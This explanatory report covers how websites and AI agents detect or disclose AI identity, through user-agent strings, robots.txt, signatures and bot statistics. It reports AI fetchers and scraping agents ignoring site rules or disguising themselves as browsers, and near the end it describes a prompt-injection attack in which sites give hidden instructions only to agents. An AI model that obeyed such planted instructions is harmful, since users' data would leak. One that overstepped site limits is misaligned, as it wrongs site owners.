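# Machine-readable signals that tell AI agents they are dealing with another AI

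## What a signal of this kind would have to tell

AI systems now read web pages, fill in forms, place orders and make phone calls. Increasingly, another AI wrote the page or is the other party to the transaction. A machine-readable signal of AI identity is any evidence that lets a program detect this without human help. The sender may supply the evidence, such as a name in a web request, a cryptographic signature or a label inside an image file. Or the receiver may have to gather it, for instance by measuring how fast a visitor moves through a site.

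Websites needed to identify automated visitors before there were AI agents. *Explaining verified bot* (Rijo, 2026) recounts that Google published a way to authenticate its search crawler in September 2006, after site owners at a conference asked for one. They wanted to tell Google's crawler from its imitators. Now some automated visitors act for a single person instead of a company, and the party that has to judge the visitor may itself be an AI.

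### Requests, headers and signatures

A web client, such as a browser, an app or a short script, requests a page from a server, the computer that hosts the site, and the server sends the page back. The request includes headers, which are short lines of text, each with a name and a value, for details such as the client's preferred language. The User-Agent header contains the user-agent string, a free-text field in which the client identifies itself and which any program can copy. The server also receives the client's network (IP) address, which it needs to reply, and can log when and where the request came in.

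Without such a signal, a site has little information about who or what is requesting a page. Cloudflare, whose network relays the traffic of a large part of the world's websites, explains in *Moving past bots vs. humans* (2026) that the server receives a request but cannot see the user behind it. The site also cannot see what happens to the page after sending it. A person may read it on a screen, or a program may archive it and feed it into a larger system.

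A public-key signature adds proof of origin that copying cannot reproduce. The signer's software generates two linked numbers, called keys. The signer keeps the private key secret and publishes the public one. The software uses the private key and a message to produce a signature. Anyone with the public key can check that the holder of the private key signed exactly that message, and changing a single character makes the check fail. Working out the private key from the public one is not feasible. Web Bot Auth, a draft internet standard, uses such signatures for web requests.

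### Crawlers, fetchers and agents

A crawler fetches pages in bulk for the company or person that runs it. Lee's *The age of agents* gives the example of GPTBot, whose one repetitive job is to fetch and index information for OpenAI. A user-triggered fetcher, such as Anthropic's Claude-User, gets a page because somebody has just asked an AI assistant a question. An agent takes actions for a person or organisation. In Lee's example, a user tells an AI to book the best round-trip flight to New York next month.

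An agent shopping for a person differs from a crawler in who sets the task, which a server log does not record. The number of requests is a poor guide too. PPC Land, a marketing news site, notes that a person shopping for a camera might open three or four pages, while an agent doing the same task can send thousands of requests. The agent's traffic can therefore look like a crawl in the log.

Specialists have not agreed on what "bot" and "agent" mean. Lee, who writes for Cloudflare, treats an agent as a type of bot, while Meunier (2025), in *Web bot auth Glossary*, a Cloudflare draft, defines a bot as a type of agent. Cloudflare's *Glossary* for its bot products defines a bot as any software application programmed to do tasks, which includes much that has nothing to do with AI.

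### Five questions in one

The question "Is it a bot?" usually combines several questions: whether the client is automated, whether it is an AI, who operates it, whom it acts for, and whether an AI made the content it sends or serves.

A script that checks a competitor's prices every morning is automated but contains no AI. The directory that Cloudflare described in *More visibility into bot traffic with BotBase and Attribution Business Insights* (2026) has categories, such as SEO and Ads Verification, for work that ordinary software can do. Even the phrase "AI crawler" mostly describes where the pages are going, and the program that fetches them doesn't need to contain a language model.

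The type of client also doesn't determine whether a human or an AI wrote the content. Someone who asks a chatbot for a restaurant review and pastes it into a form by hand is a human client delivering AI content, while a library's archiving program that copies a novelist's website is an automated client collecting human content.

The operator and the person served are harder to keep apart, because a single name often covers both. Many agents browse through remote browsers rented from companies such as Browserbase, and under the scheme Lee describes, the browser platform signs the requests. Two customers with opposite intentions can therefore have the same valid signature. Rijo reports that since July 2026 Cloudflare has labelled such services "Intermediary" and reserved "Direct" for a single operator on its own infrastructure. Even when a known operator acts for itself, its purpose can be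 unclear. Weiss, Albertson and Lanfear complain in *Content Independence Day, one year on* that Google uses one crawler for both search and its AI products, so a publisher who recognises the crawler still cannot tell what a given visit is for.

Meunier's draft lists three things a client might want to prove: which organisation provides it, which user account it acts for, or some attribute that falls short of an identity. The list does not include whether the client is an AI, though an attribute could in principle indicate this.

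Cloudflare's engineers write that "there are wanted bots and there are unwanted humans," and that a site owner needs to know whether the traffic is an attack, whether the load is worth bearing and whether anyone will see the ads, rather than whether the visitor is a bot. That seems right for a shop or a newspaper deciding whom to let in. It is less convincing for a company collecting training text, which needs to know whether a machine wrote the page, or for an agent in a negotiation, which may want to know what kind of party it is dealing with and whose interests that party serves. Identity alone also does not guarantee responsible behaviour, which is the reason Cloudflare gave in October 2026, in *Continuous accountability for Verified bots*, when it announced continuous checks on whether bots it had already verified respect site owners' stated preferences.

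### Four cases

The answers can combine in awkward ways. Consider four situations.

An AI company's crawler visits a personal blog to collect text for training. A shopping agent works inside its user's own browser, where the user is already logged in to the shop, so its requests carry the user's address, account and browser name. A scraper, a program that copies a site's content, uses the name of a well-known AI crawler to try to get access to a site. A booking agent phones a restaurant to reserve a table, and the restaurant's AI receptionist answers.

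| Case | Automated? | An AI? | Operator | Acts for | AI-made content? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training crawler at a blog | Yes | Not necessarily | An AI company | The same company | It brings none, but the blog's posts may be |
| Shopping agent in the user's browser | In part: user and agent share the session | Yes | The user, with a company's software | The user | Any message or review it types |
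| Scraper under a borrowed name | Yes | Unknown | Unknown, and not the company it names | Unknown | It brings none |
| Booking agent and AI receptionist | Yes, at both ends | Yes, at both ends | A different company at each end | The diner; the restaurant | The speech on both sides |

A blogger wants to know who is crawling the blog, and the crawler's operator may want to know whether a person wrote the posts. A phone call poses another difficulty because a voice line carries no request headers or user-agent string. The sound of the voice is evidence of whether the speaker is an AI, but a person who cannot speak and uses a speech synthesiser also has an artificial voice.

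### Four kinds of evidence

A declared signal is a statement of identity or origin that anyone can make without proof. The user-agent string is the standard example, and a caller's opening statement "I'm an AI assistant" is another. A signed signal is a statement with a cryptographic signature that the receiver can check against a published key.

An inferred signal comes from traffic, behaviour or style and needs no cooperation from the sender. For example, Cloudflare began offering its customers a script that runs in the visitor's browser, evaluates behaviour over the whole session and continually updates the visitor's score (*Precursor introduces session-based bot detection*, 2026). A content mark, finally, is a visible label, metadata record or watermark indicating that an AI made a text, image, sound or video. It describes the content and not the party that delivers it, so a mark on a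 product photo gives no information about who is browsing the shop.

Anyone who relies on these signals can miss an AI or mistake a human for one. With inferred signals, reducing one error increases the other. Cloudflare scores each request from 1 to 99, and its *Bot classes* treats scores below 30 as automated and the rest as human. Raising that threshold would catch more machines but also flag more people. Some groups are more likely to be misclassified than others. Cloudflare's own examples of humans whose browsing no longer fits the old patterns include a visually impaired person using a screen reader and employees whose company routes all their traffic through a proxy.

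The reliability of a flag also depends on how common AI visitors are. Suppose 100 of 1,000 visitors are AI agents, and a detector catches 90 of them while wrongly flagging only 5% of the 900 humans. It then flags 135 visitors, 45 of whom are human, so one flag in three is wrong.

The site correctly identifies the scraper with the borrowed name as a machine but is wrong about whose it is, so the case fits neither error. This is impersonation, which means claiming to be a particular machine or operator that one is not. In concealment, an AI presents itself as a human or an ordinary browser. Cloudflare accused the AI search company Perplexity of doing this in August 2025, in a dispute that PPC Land has followed.

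Impersonation and concealment call for different defences. An impersonator claims to be a particular company's client, and a site can test that claim against the keys or network addresses the company publishes. A client that hides by posing as an ordinary browser can't be checked this way, because there is no list of the billions of real browsers. Signatures help a great deal against impersonation but hardly at all against concealment, since a client that wants to hide can leave its requests unsigned.

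Concealment doesn't require bad intent. The shopping agent sends the name of its user's browser because it runs in that browser. Meunier mentions agents built on Chromium, the open-source base of Google's Chrome, that identify themselves as Chromium so that pages display properly, though their developers would still like sites to be able to tell them apart.

### How much of the traffic is automated

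The best-known figure for automated web traffic is Cloudflare's. On 3 June 2026 its chief executive, Matthew Prince, posted data that put automated systems at 57.4% of requests for web content and people at 42.6%, according to PPC Land. *‘Bots have now passed human traffic online,’ Cloudflare boss laments* (Tyson, 2026) gave 57.5% a day later. Articles were still repeating 57.4% in October, though the figure dates from the first week of June. In August The Stack reported 60.5% from Cloudflare's data. Cloudflare's *The Internet has a second audience* (2026), dated 30 September, gives only "more than half", with AI agents as the fastest-growing part.

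The percentage covers less traffic than the headlines suggest. According to Cloudflare's *Glossary* for Radar, its public statistics site, the default chart covers requests for HTML, the text and structure of a page, and leaves out images, scripts, fonts and the calls that programs make to one another. Across all requests, bots are a minority. TechnologyChecker's *What Percentage of Internet Traffic Is Bots?* (2026), which draws on the same Radar data, puts their share at 35.49% for July to September 2026, up from 30.13% a year earlier.

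flyingpenguin's *Cloudflare CEO is Lying to You About the Bot Traffic Jump*, an angry blog post, accuses Prince of passing off the HTML number as a fact about the whole internet. The complaint about the wording is fair, but the all-requests number is no neutral count of visitors either. A browser that opens one page goes on to request every picture and script on it, while a crawler after text can stop at the HTML, so counting everything inflates the human side. For the question of who is reading web pages, the HTML figure is probably the better one. It still comes from a single company's network, which by Weiss and colleagues' account carries a little over 20% of the web.

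The chart also relies on an inferred signal, subject to both errors, because it counts requests with bot scores below 30. TechnologyChecker found that the bot share of all requests jumped by about two points in the United States, Germany and Singapore on the same day, 24 September 2026, and interpreted this as a change in classification, not behaviour. The June milestone is doubtful for a similar reason. TechRadar's *Cloudflare report reveals global internet internet traffic grew 19% in 2025* reports that non-AI bots alone made half of all HTML requests that year, already more than humans did. That is hard to reconcile with the claim that machines overtook people for the first time in 2026.

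None of these percentages measures AI's share of traffic. Weiss and colleagues write that "agent traffic" crossed a historic threshold, but their evidence is that more than half of traffic is non-human, which bears on the first of the five questions, while their claim concerns the second. In the 2025 data, AI bots made 4.2% of HTML requests, with Googlebot counted separately at 4.5%. TechnologyChecker put AI crawlers, assistants and AI search together at about a third of bot traffic in June 2026. Radar counts AI traffic by matching self-declared user-agent strings against a public list of known AI names, so it misses any AI that sends an ordinary browser's string.

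## Declared identity: user-agent strings, robots.txt and how far they have been honoured

Since the 1990s, automated clients have identified themselves to websites with a user-agent string, and site owners have used a file called robots.txt to list pages that clients should leave alone. The file's rules apply to clients by the name in that string, which each client chooses for itself, and nothing enforces them.

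### Why ChatGPT's fetcher calls itself Mozilla

Cui, Zha and colleagues, in *The Odyssey of robots.txt Governance*, logged a visit from ChatGPT's user-triggered fetcher to their own server in March 2025. Without the link to OpenAI's documentation at the end, the user-agent string was:

```
Mozilla/5.0 AppleWebKit/537.36 (KHTML, like Gecko); compatible; ChatGPT-User/1.0
```

Only the last item identifies the client. The rest is left over from three decades of browsers imitating each other.

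In the mid-1990s Netscape's browser, which called itself Mozilla in its user-agent string, could display features that most of its rivals could not. Many site owners set their servers to look for that name and send plainer pages to browsers without it. Microsoft wanted Internet Explorer to get the better pages, so it started the browser's string with "Mozilla" and put the real name further back, after the word "compatible". The developers of KHTML, the engine of a Linux browser, later added "like Gecko" to their string because servers had started to favour Gecko, the engine of Mozilla's newer browsers. Apple kept the phrase when it built Safari's engine from KHTML, and so did Google when it built Chrome on Apple's engine.

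These companies mostly wanted servers to stop withholding pages their browsers could display, but the effect on the user-agent string was the same as if they had meant to deceive. Once servers treated clients differently based on their names, developers had a reason to send the name that got the best treatment.

### A file of requests

Martijn Koster, a software engineer who ran an early web directory, proposed robots.txt in 1994. A badly written crawler could overload a small server, and the file gave the server's owner a way to steer it. A crawler that follows the convention requests the file from a fixed place at the top level of the site before it requests anything else. It then looks for the group of rules with its own name. A short file might look like this:

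```
User-agent: GPTBot
Disallow: /

User-agent: *
Disallow: /drafts/
```

The lone slash stands for the whole site, so this owner wants GPTBot, OpenAI's training crawler, to stay out. The asterisk covers all clients without a group of their own, which may read everything except the drafts folder. A crawler with its own group skips the asterisk group, so an owner who adds a permissive group for one crawler also releases it from every general rule, sometimes by mistake.

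The convention stayed informal for 28 years. In 2022 the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many of the internet's technical standards, issued it as RFC 9309, with Koster as a co-author. The standard settles cases that crawler developers had handled differently. If the server fails while sending the file, the crawler must treat the whole site as off limits. If the file doesn't exist, the crawler may fetch anything. A crawler should not normally use a stored copy of the file for more than 24 hours.

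RFC 9309 also states that the rules are not a form of access authorisation. *terms.txt* (2026), which proposes a protocol to add consent and payment terms, notes that the server therefore does nothing to enforce robots.txt. It describes the file as a preference signal that is expected to work as a licensing system.

Some names in robots.txt don't belong to any crawler. Google uses the same crawler for search and AI, so blocking it also removes a site from Google's search results. Google therefore lets site owners write a rule for "Google-Extended", a name that never appears in requests and is used only to refuse AI training. Apple has a similar name. Liu, Luo and colleagues (2025) point out in *Somesite I Used To Crawl* that a firewall can't replace this kind of rule, because there is no separate visitor to block.

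### Who has written rules for AI crawlers

Liu and colleagues followed 40,455 consistently popular sites from October 2022 to October 2024, using copies of their robots.txt files from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. Before OpenAI announced GPTBot in August 2023, almost none of the files mentioned AI crawlers. By October 2024, 12–14% of the largest sites and 8–10% of the rest banned at least one AI crawler completely. In *AI Bots and Robots.txt*, Calvano (2025) found rules for GPTBot on almost 21% of the top 1,000 sites by July 2025.

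Some sites, however, became more open to GPTBot. Liu and colleagues counted 484 sites that removed their restrictions on it between August 2023 and October 2024. Many belonged to publishers such as Condé Nast that had sold OpenAI a licence. Another 79 sites explicitly allowed GPTBot, among them shops and some popular right-wing misinformation sites, which may have wanted their material in the models.

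Zyte's *State of Web Access 2026* (2026) reports that 12.7% of sites ban AI crawlers by name and another 27.2% ban all bots by using an asterisk as the user-agent. The second figure is hard to reconcile with Liu and colleagues, who found such a blanket ban on fewer than 2% of their sites. The two-year gap and different sample could explain some of the difference, but they are unlikely to explain a more than thirteenfold increase. Zyte also has a possible conflict of interest because it sells web-scraping services. Its figure for bans by name fits the earlier work much better.

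These counts show what owners wrote, which can differ greatly from what they want. Cui and colleagues examined 98 sites whose written policies prohibit the use of their content for AI training. Only 43 banned GPTBot completely in robots.txt, none banned all the training crawlers on the list, and 18 allowed them all. The study also found 5,880 cases where the rules for an AI company's own crawler conflicted with those for Common Crawl, whose archive many AI companies train on.

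Small sites have even less control. Liu and colleagues surveyed 203 artists who share their work online. More than 97% wanted some mechanism to keep crawlers off their sites, but 59% had never heard of robots.txt. They then checked more than 1,100 artists' websites and found that most of the hosting companies behind them did not let customers edit the file. Squarespace offered a button that adds a ban on ten AI user-agent names, and 17% of the 293 artists hosted there had switched it on. The absence of a rule is therefore weak evidence that an owner doesn't mind, and a crawler that honours robots.txt can still collect a great deal of work that its creators would have refused to share with it.

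### Tests in 2024 and 2025

Kim, Bock and colleagues (2025), in *Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives*, analysed 40 days of web logs from 36 sites at their own university. They studied 130 bots that named themselves and many that did not. On one site, they replaced the robots.txt file with successively stricter versions, from a request to slow down to a ban on the whole site. Bots complied less often as the file became stricter. Some kinds of bot, including AI search crawlers, rarely fetched the file at all.

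Part of that drop in compliance under stricter rules may come from the rules themselves. A bot that visits twice a week satisfies a request to wait between pages even if its operator has never heard of robots.txt, but it can satisfy a ban only by staying away. The stricter files were also tested on only one university site, which is a small sample. Kim and colleagues also suspected that some visitors were using other bots' names. If they were right, any count of violations by bot name attributes some of them to the wrong operator.

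Liu and colleagues ran a cleaner test on fewer bots. They built two small websites, one with a robots.txt file that banned every client with an asterisk and one with a file that banned each AI crawler by name. They linked to both sites from their own pages and waited from September 2024 to March 2025. Nine AI crawlers visited unprompted. Seven obeyed the files: those of Amazon, Apple, Common Crawl, Anthropic and Meta, and two of OpenAI's. ByteDance's Bytespider fetched the file and then took the pages anyway. ChatGPT-User visited once without reading the file, and the researchers could not explain the visit because none of them had asked ChatGPT for anything.

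In November 2024 the team asked ChatGPT and Meta's assistant to open pages on the test sites. Both fetchers requested robots.txt first and then did not fetch the pages. The team also tested small apps in ChatGPT's store that fetch pages through other companies' servers. Of the 23 fetchers behind these apps, 20 never requested robots.txt, and only one read it and obeyed.

Among the crawlers tested, those whose operators had promised to follow robots.txt almost always did. ByteDance, whose crawler broke the rules, had made no such promise. There are more ordinary explanations for this pattern than the promises themselves. Most of the clients that complied were bulk crawlers, which lose very little by skipping one site out of millions. Their operators can build in the check once and avoid a public dispute, and Liu and colleagues counted more than thirty copyright lawsuits over AI under way at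 the time. The researchers also identified crawlers by their names and network addresses, so they could not have detected violations by a client posing as a browser.

No law forced these companies to publish a policy on robots.txt, so a company that didn't intend to follow the file could keep quiet, as ByteDance did. A published promise therefore mostly describes what the company has already decided to do, and it lasts only until the company changes its mind.

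Even before the policies changed, ChatGPT-User disobeyed robots.txt at least once. In the March 2025 test, Cui and colleagues allowed it everywhere except one folder and told ChatGPT to summarise a page in that folder. The log shows a request for robots.txt and, within the same second, a request for the forbidden page. Four months earlier, Liu's team had seen the fetcher obey a file that banned it from the whole site. It may have handled the partial ban badly, or OpenAI may have changed something between the two tests. One visit isn't enough to tell which.

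The other evidence in the same study is weaker, because a chatbot can get a page without visiting it. In May 2024, Cui and colleagues asked ChatGPT for current prices and rankings from five websites that banned ChatGPT-User. It answered between 36% and 60% of the questions correctly, depending on the site, and they took this as proof that it had visited the sites despite the ban. Seiden, Kim and colleagues showed how a chatbot can get pages indirectly in *Identifying AI Web Scrapers Using Canary Tokens* (2026). They set up 20 websites that gave every visiting scraper different facts, then asked 18 chatbots about those facts. If one scraper read that Alice came from New York and another that she came from Los Angeles, a chatbot that kept answering "Los Angeles" had got its information through the second scraper.

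Several chatbots repeated facts that only search engines' crawlers had received, and some answered from stored copies. A ban in robots.txt, or even taking the site offline, did little to stop chatbots from repeating content that a search engine had already indexed. A correct answer in ChatGPT is therefore poor evidence that ChatGPT-User broke a rule.

Cui and colleagues also asked whether models could recite text from sites that ban their makers' crawlers. Gemini 1.0 Pro closely reproduced 112 of 1,796 sentences. However, the prompt gave the commercial models a large hint by listing words from the sentence they had to produce. The sentences also date from before May 2023, and OpenAI didn't announce GPTBot until that August. Much of this text was probably first collected before any AI-specific rule applied to it.

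### When a person has asked for the page

The test results for ChatGPT-User are now mostly of historical interest, because OpenAI no longer promises that this fetcher will comply with robots.txt. The company removed that commitment from its documentation on 9 December 2025, according to PPC Land. OpenAI now says that a user starts these visits and that robots.txt rules "may not apply". It still promises that GPTBot and the crawler for ChatGPT's search index will comply.

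Perplexity's fetcher, Perplexity-User, also generally ignores robots.txt. Google took the same position in March 2026, when it added Google-Agent to its list of user-triggered fetchers. Anthropic, by contrast, confirmed in February 2026 that all three of its bots, including Claude-User, follow robots.txt.

The companies that claim an exemption compare their assistants to browsers. Browsers don't check robots.txt before opening an address that a person types, and users don't expect them to. The companies argue that when a person asks an assistant to open the same page, a human has still chosen it. Koster's convention was for programs that roam through sites on their own, and RFC 9309 describes its subject as "automatic clients known as crawlers". On this reading, a site that bans ChatGPT-User is trying to dictate which software its readers may use.

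Anthropic's policy contains no exception for visits that a user started. The best argument for this concerns what happens to the page afterwards. *Fetch, Read, Reuse* (Chen, Canini and colleagues, 2026) notes that a browser gives the page to a person, while an assistant's fetcher gives it to software, which arguably makes robots.txt relevant. The person may never see the page, its adverts or its author's name. Very often the user didn't choose the page either, but asked a question and left the assistant to decide which sites to open.

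Chen and colleagues also found that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, the maker of the Grok chatbot, all keep pages that they fetched for one user and answer other users' questions from the stored copy. After a page changed, answers could reflect the old version for half an hour to more than a day. Sharing pages between users weakens the browser comparison more directly, because one person's request is a decent reason to fetch a page for that person but a much weaker reason to use it in answers to others. Anthropic's obedience to robots.txt therefore governs whether Claude-User collects a page, but not how many answers use that page.

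Publishers can still write a rule for ChatGPT-User, and many do, but they may confuse it with OAI-SearchBot, the separate crawler for ChatGPT's search results. Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Says Robots.txt May Not Apply To ChatGPT’s Fetch Bot* warns that sites that ban both lose their place in those results, because OpenAI follows the rule for OAI-SearchBot, but OpenAI may still ignore the ban on the ChatGPT-User fetcher.

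### What measurements from 2026 add

The most quoted figures on how often AI bots ignore robots.txt come from TollBit, which sells publishers a paywall for bots and so benefits when they lose faith in the file. TollBit's *State of the AI Bots* (2025) reported that 13.26% of AI bot requests bypassed robots.txt in the second quarter of 2025, up from 3.3% at the end of 2024. For the last quarter of 2025, Digiday used TollBit's data to report 30% overall and 42% for ChatGPT-User alone, but WIRED reported 13%.

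The next report, for the first half of 2026, uses a different measure again. According to Search Engine Journal's summary, about 15% of identified AI page fetchers reached pages that European sites had disallowed. This appears to be a share of fetchers, whereas the earlier figures are shares of requests, so we can't infer from the drop from 30% to 15% whether behaviour improved. ChatGPT-User opened off-limits pages on almost half of the European sites whose robots.txt named it, and Bytespider and Youbot did so about as often.

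TollBit counts every request for a disallowed page as a bypass, whether or not the operator has promised to obey robots.txt. The count is a fair measure of how well a publisher's ban works, but it doesn't reliably show which companies break their promises, because OpenAI no longer promises that ChatGPT-User will obey the file. The count also depends on which sites ban an agent, since requests to sites without a ban aren't counted. Only 9% of European sites ban Claude-User, compared with 26% in North America. As PPC Land remarks, a low count for a newer agent may only mean that the agent is little known.

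Chen and colleagues ran an independent check between September and November 2026. They used the APIs of AI services to ask about pages on two websites that the researchers owned. Each address contained a unique tag, so they could match every visit to the question that prompted it without relying on the user-agent string.

| Operator | Name in the request | Stated policy for user-triggered fetches | Did it request robots.txt? |
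|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude-User | Follows robots.txt | Yes, within the hour before 99.9% of page requests |
| OpenAI | ChatGPT-User | Rules "may not apply" | No |
| xAI | An ordinary macOS browser | None stated | No request that could be tied to it |

Chen and colleagues measured whether each fetcher requested robots.txt. They could not observe violations because their test sites allowed every crawler on every page. A fetcher that never requests the file could still comply by using a copy retrieved by another of the company's bots, but that seems a generous interpretation given that OpenAI disclaims the rules in its own documentation. For Claude-User, the result is good evidence that Anthropic has built in the check, and somewhat weaker evidence that the fetcher would obey a ban.

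The xAI row is the most troubling for anyone who relies on declared names. Its fetcher used an ordinary browser's user-agent string, sent a median of six requests per question, and used more than a thousand networks. In a sample of 100 of these requests, only 38 came from hosting companies. A site owner who wants to block Grok therefore has no name to list in robots.txt and will find little sign of its visits in the server log. Seiden and colleagues found that many of the chatbots they tested also used browser strings, and some went through a series of them. Cloudflare's accusation that Perplexity disguised its crawler fits the same pattern.

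A conventional crawler's developers decide once, in code, how it treats robots.txt, but an agent that runs on a language model may decide in each task whether to read the file and how to interpret it. *ScrapeBench* (2026) tested whether agents keep to legal limits when asked to scrape a site. An agent running on OpenAI's GPT fetched robots.txt in 100% of cases and the site's terms of service in 82.8%, but complied in only 14.2%. When agents explained why they had scraped a site that prohibited it, they most often said that robots.txt allowed it, disregarding the terms of service. Most agents also stopped checking either document when the prompt contained a strong legal warning.

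These agents read robots.txt, which AI systems are usually accused of ignoring, but gave it too much weight by treating the lack of a ban as permission. This mistake will be common because many owners prohibit AI training in their terms but put no restrictions in robots.txt.

### New preferences and old law

A rule in robots.txt names a client and a set of pages, but there is no standard way for it to specify what the client may do with a page after fetching it. Most of the argument is now about that use. The IETF set up a working group on AI preferences in 2025 to fill the gap. Its drafts define terms for uses such as AI training, and a site owner could put these terms in robots.txt or in a header sent with each page. The owner could then refuse training in general without knowing the name of every company's crawler.

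Cloudflare's own scheme has three levels, according to PPC Land. "Immediate" lets a bot use the page but store nothing, "reference" lets it index the page, quote from it and link back, and "full" lets it summarise and reproduce the content. All such vocabularies share the weakness of the original robots.txt file, and adoption can be slow. In October 2024, Liu and colleagues found "noai", an earlier page tag meant to keep content out of AI training, on 17 of the 10,000 most popular sites.

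The ban on circumventing access controls in US copyright law has so far not helped site owners enforce robots.txt. The publisher Ziff Davis argued that OpenAI broke the ban when it crawled past the file, but in December 2025 a federal judge in New York dismissed that claim, comparing robots.txt to a sign asking visitors to keep off the grass. The decision did not settle whether the copying itself infringed copyright, and a court could still treat the file as evidence that a crawler's operator knew the owner objected.

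The EU's 2019 copyright directive allows companies to mine text and data unless the rights holder has reserved those rights, and it suggests reserving them in machine-readable form for online content. Robots.txt is an obvious way to do this, so a rule that cannot block a crawler may still withdraw its legal permission to mine the site. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI also commits its signatories to follow robots.txt. Liu and colleagues found that bans on AI crawlers rose again after August 2024, when the EU's AI Act came into force, but they could show only that the two coincided.

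*Get In, Decide, Prove* (2026) reports on a retailer's lawsuit against the developer of a shopping agent that worked inside customers' accounts. The dispute centred on the developer's choice not to identify the agent in its user-agent string. In August 2026 a federal appeals court vacated the retailer's preliminary injunction, so the agent can operate for now. The court did not rule that agents may always hide their identity, and the decision did not concern robots.txt.

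### What this suggests about a voluntary "I am an AI"

If AI clients could voluntarily add a line to their requests stating that they are AI, then, going by robots.txt, large companies with a public name to protect would mostly use it, at least where they lost little by it. Smaller operators often wouldn't bother, just as the 20 app fetchers never requested robots.txt. A company could also change overnight which of its clients the line covered. OpenAI exempted its most visible fetcher from robots.txt simply by editing a documentation page, and it could as easily decide that an assistant acting for a person is not "an AI" in the relevant sense.

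A receiver could learn something from the user-agent line if a visitor included it, but very little from its absence. Even if most known AI companies used the line, a visitor without it could still be an AI.

Servers' reactions would matter more than the wording of the standard. In late 2024, Liu and colleagues found that 14% of the 10,000 most popular sites refused requests under two of Anthropic's crawler names. Only 2% of those sites also had a rule for the names in robots.txt, so a crawler that checked the file could usually learn of the refusal only by making a request. *Agent-Targeted Cloaking on the Web* (2026) reports that a fifth to a quarter of sites now refuse a declared AI agent because of a name it cannot prove, but let Anthropic's verified fetcher in. This is close to the situation that produced "like Gecko", and some developers will use another agent's user-agent string if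 it gets them the article when their own gets an error page.

The comparison with robots.txt is imperfect, though, and some of the differences favour declaration. Following robots.txt means giving up a page that the operator wants, whereas any loss from stating "I am an AI" depends on how the receiver responds. A declaration is also easier to automate. The operator's software can attach a fixed line to every request without involving the model, but an agent that follows a site's instructions has to find and interpret them, which the agents in ScrapeBench did badly.

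ChatGPT-User may be the most useful precedent here, because it shows that a fetcher can stop following robots.txt and still identify itself accurately. OpenAI stopped promising to follow robots.txt in December 2025, and by the following autumn the fetcher no longer requested the file in Chen and colleagues' tests. It still identified itself by name every time, even though more sites ban ChatGPT-User than any other fetcher of its kind.

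A missing AI declaration is also harder to detect than a robots.txt violation. A site owner can catch a named crawler breaking robots.txt because the ban and the forbidden request are both on record. When a client doesn't declare that it is an AI, the log contains nothing to check that omission against. Chen and colleagues could expose Grok's fetcher only because they had asked the questions themselves and put a tag in every address. An ordinary website would have recorded the same requests as visits from a few Mac users.

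## Why an AI would declare itself, hide or impersonate another

ChatGPT's fetcher identifies itself even to sites that ban it, while Grok's passes for a person using a Mac. The operator, rather than the AI model, usually makes this choice when writing the user-agent string into the software. What the operator gains or loses depends mostly on how websites treat visitors that identify themselves as AI.

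### Cheap talk and costly signals

Economists use the term cheap talk for a claim that takes no money or effort to make and that the listener cannot check, such as a user-agent string. Cheap talk can still be informative when both sides want the same outcome. A user who reads only Spanish gains nothing if the browser requests German pages, so the server can trust the language header. When a client would benefit from lying, its claims carry little information.

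A costly signal is an act that is much harder or more expensive for someone who is faking than for someone who is not. In the economist Michael Spence's classic example from 1973, a university degree can show an employer that an applicant is able if less able people find it much harder to get one. Expense alone isn't enough. If a site charged every bot a dollar per visit, payment would show only that the visit was worth a dollar to somebody.

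RFC 3514 is an extreme case of cheap talk. The security researcher Steven Bellovin published it as a joke on 1 April 2003, in the same series as real internet standards. It notes that firewalls have trouble telling malicious traffic from traffic that is merely unusual, and proposes that attackers set a spare bit in each packet of data to 1 while everyone else leaves it at 0, so that firewalls can drop every packet with a 1. The scheme depends on the cooperation of attackers, who would lose by cooperating. A 1 would be credible, since nobody gains by falsely confessing to an attack, but a 0 would be uninformative because attackers would send it too.

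An "I am an AI" signal has some of the same weakness. But some sites welcome AI visitors, unlike attackers, and a well-known operator has something to lose if someone catches it hiding that its agent is an AI.

### When honesty pays

Suppose an operator is deciding whether its client should declare itself at a certain site. If it does, the site admits it with probability a_d, and the visit is worth v to the operator. The site may also offer some reward b for declaring, such as a version of the page that is easier for software to read. If the client hides, the site admits it with probability a_h, which is usually higher, but there is a chance q that somebody catches it, and the operator then loses L. Honest declaration pays when:

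```
a_d·v + b ≥ a_h·v − q·L
```

As an invented example, let v = 1, so that L is measured in visits. The site admits 60% of declared AI clients and 95% of hidden ones, and the reward for declaring is 0.05. Declaring is then worth 0.60 + 0.05 = 0.65, and hiding is worth 0.95 minus the expected penalty q·L. Declaring is at least as good as hiding if that penalty is at least 0.30, which requires an L of at least 3 if the chance of getting caught is 0.1, or at least 1 if the chance is 0.3.

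The site's own policy changes the result a great deal:

| How the site treats declared AI clients | a_d | b | Smallest L if q = 0.1 | Smallest L if q = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses them all | 0 | 0 | 9.5 | About 3.2 |
| Admits 60% | 0.60 | 0.05 | 3 | 1 |
| Admits 90% | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0 | 0 |

If a site refuses every declared agent, it needs a heavy penalty to deter agents from hiding what they are, but it needs none if it treats declared agents almost as well as people.

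The real chance of getting caught on a single visit is probably far below 0.1. If it is one in a million, L in the 60% example would have to be at least 300,000 visits. A large AI company can lose that much, because a network like Cloudflare can block its clients at many sites at once, and the company also risks lawsuits and damage to its reputation. Somebody running a homemade scraper from rented addresses can start again under a new name the next day. The same penalty may therefore keep large companies honest but have little effect on the clients that site owners know least about.

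False accusations also make the penalty a weaker deterrent. If an operator may be punished for other people's traffic even when it declares itself, only the extra risk from hiding gives it a reason to be honest.

### Pages that only agents see

The formula leaves out one risk of declaring. An agent that declares itself is easy to recognise, and a server that recognises it can send it a different page from the one people get. *A Whole New World* (Zychlinski, 2025) describes sites that look harmless to human visitors and security scanners but give agents hidden instructions, for example to hand over private data. The user may never find out, since no person sees that page. Zychlinski built a small site of this kind and tested it on a coding agent running models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The attack worked with all three, though this small test is weak evidence of how often today's agents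 would fall for it.

An operator can have a respectable reason for concealment, since one defence Zychlinski suggests is to make agents blend in with human visitors. If a declared client loses an average of 0.05 per visit to hostile pages, that loss cancels the reward in the example, and L must be at least 3.5 instead of 3 when q is 0.1. Hiding gives only partial protection because a hostile site can also look for traces that agents leave in their browser settings, network addresses and mouse movements.

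### Cloudflare's accusation against Perplexity

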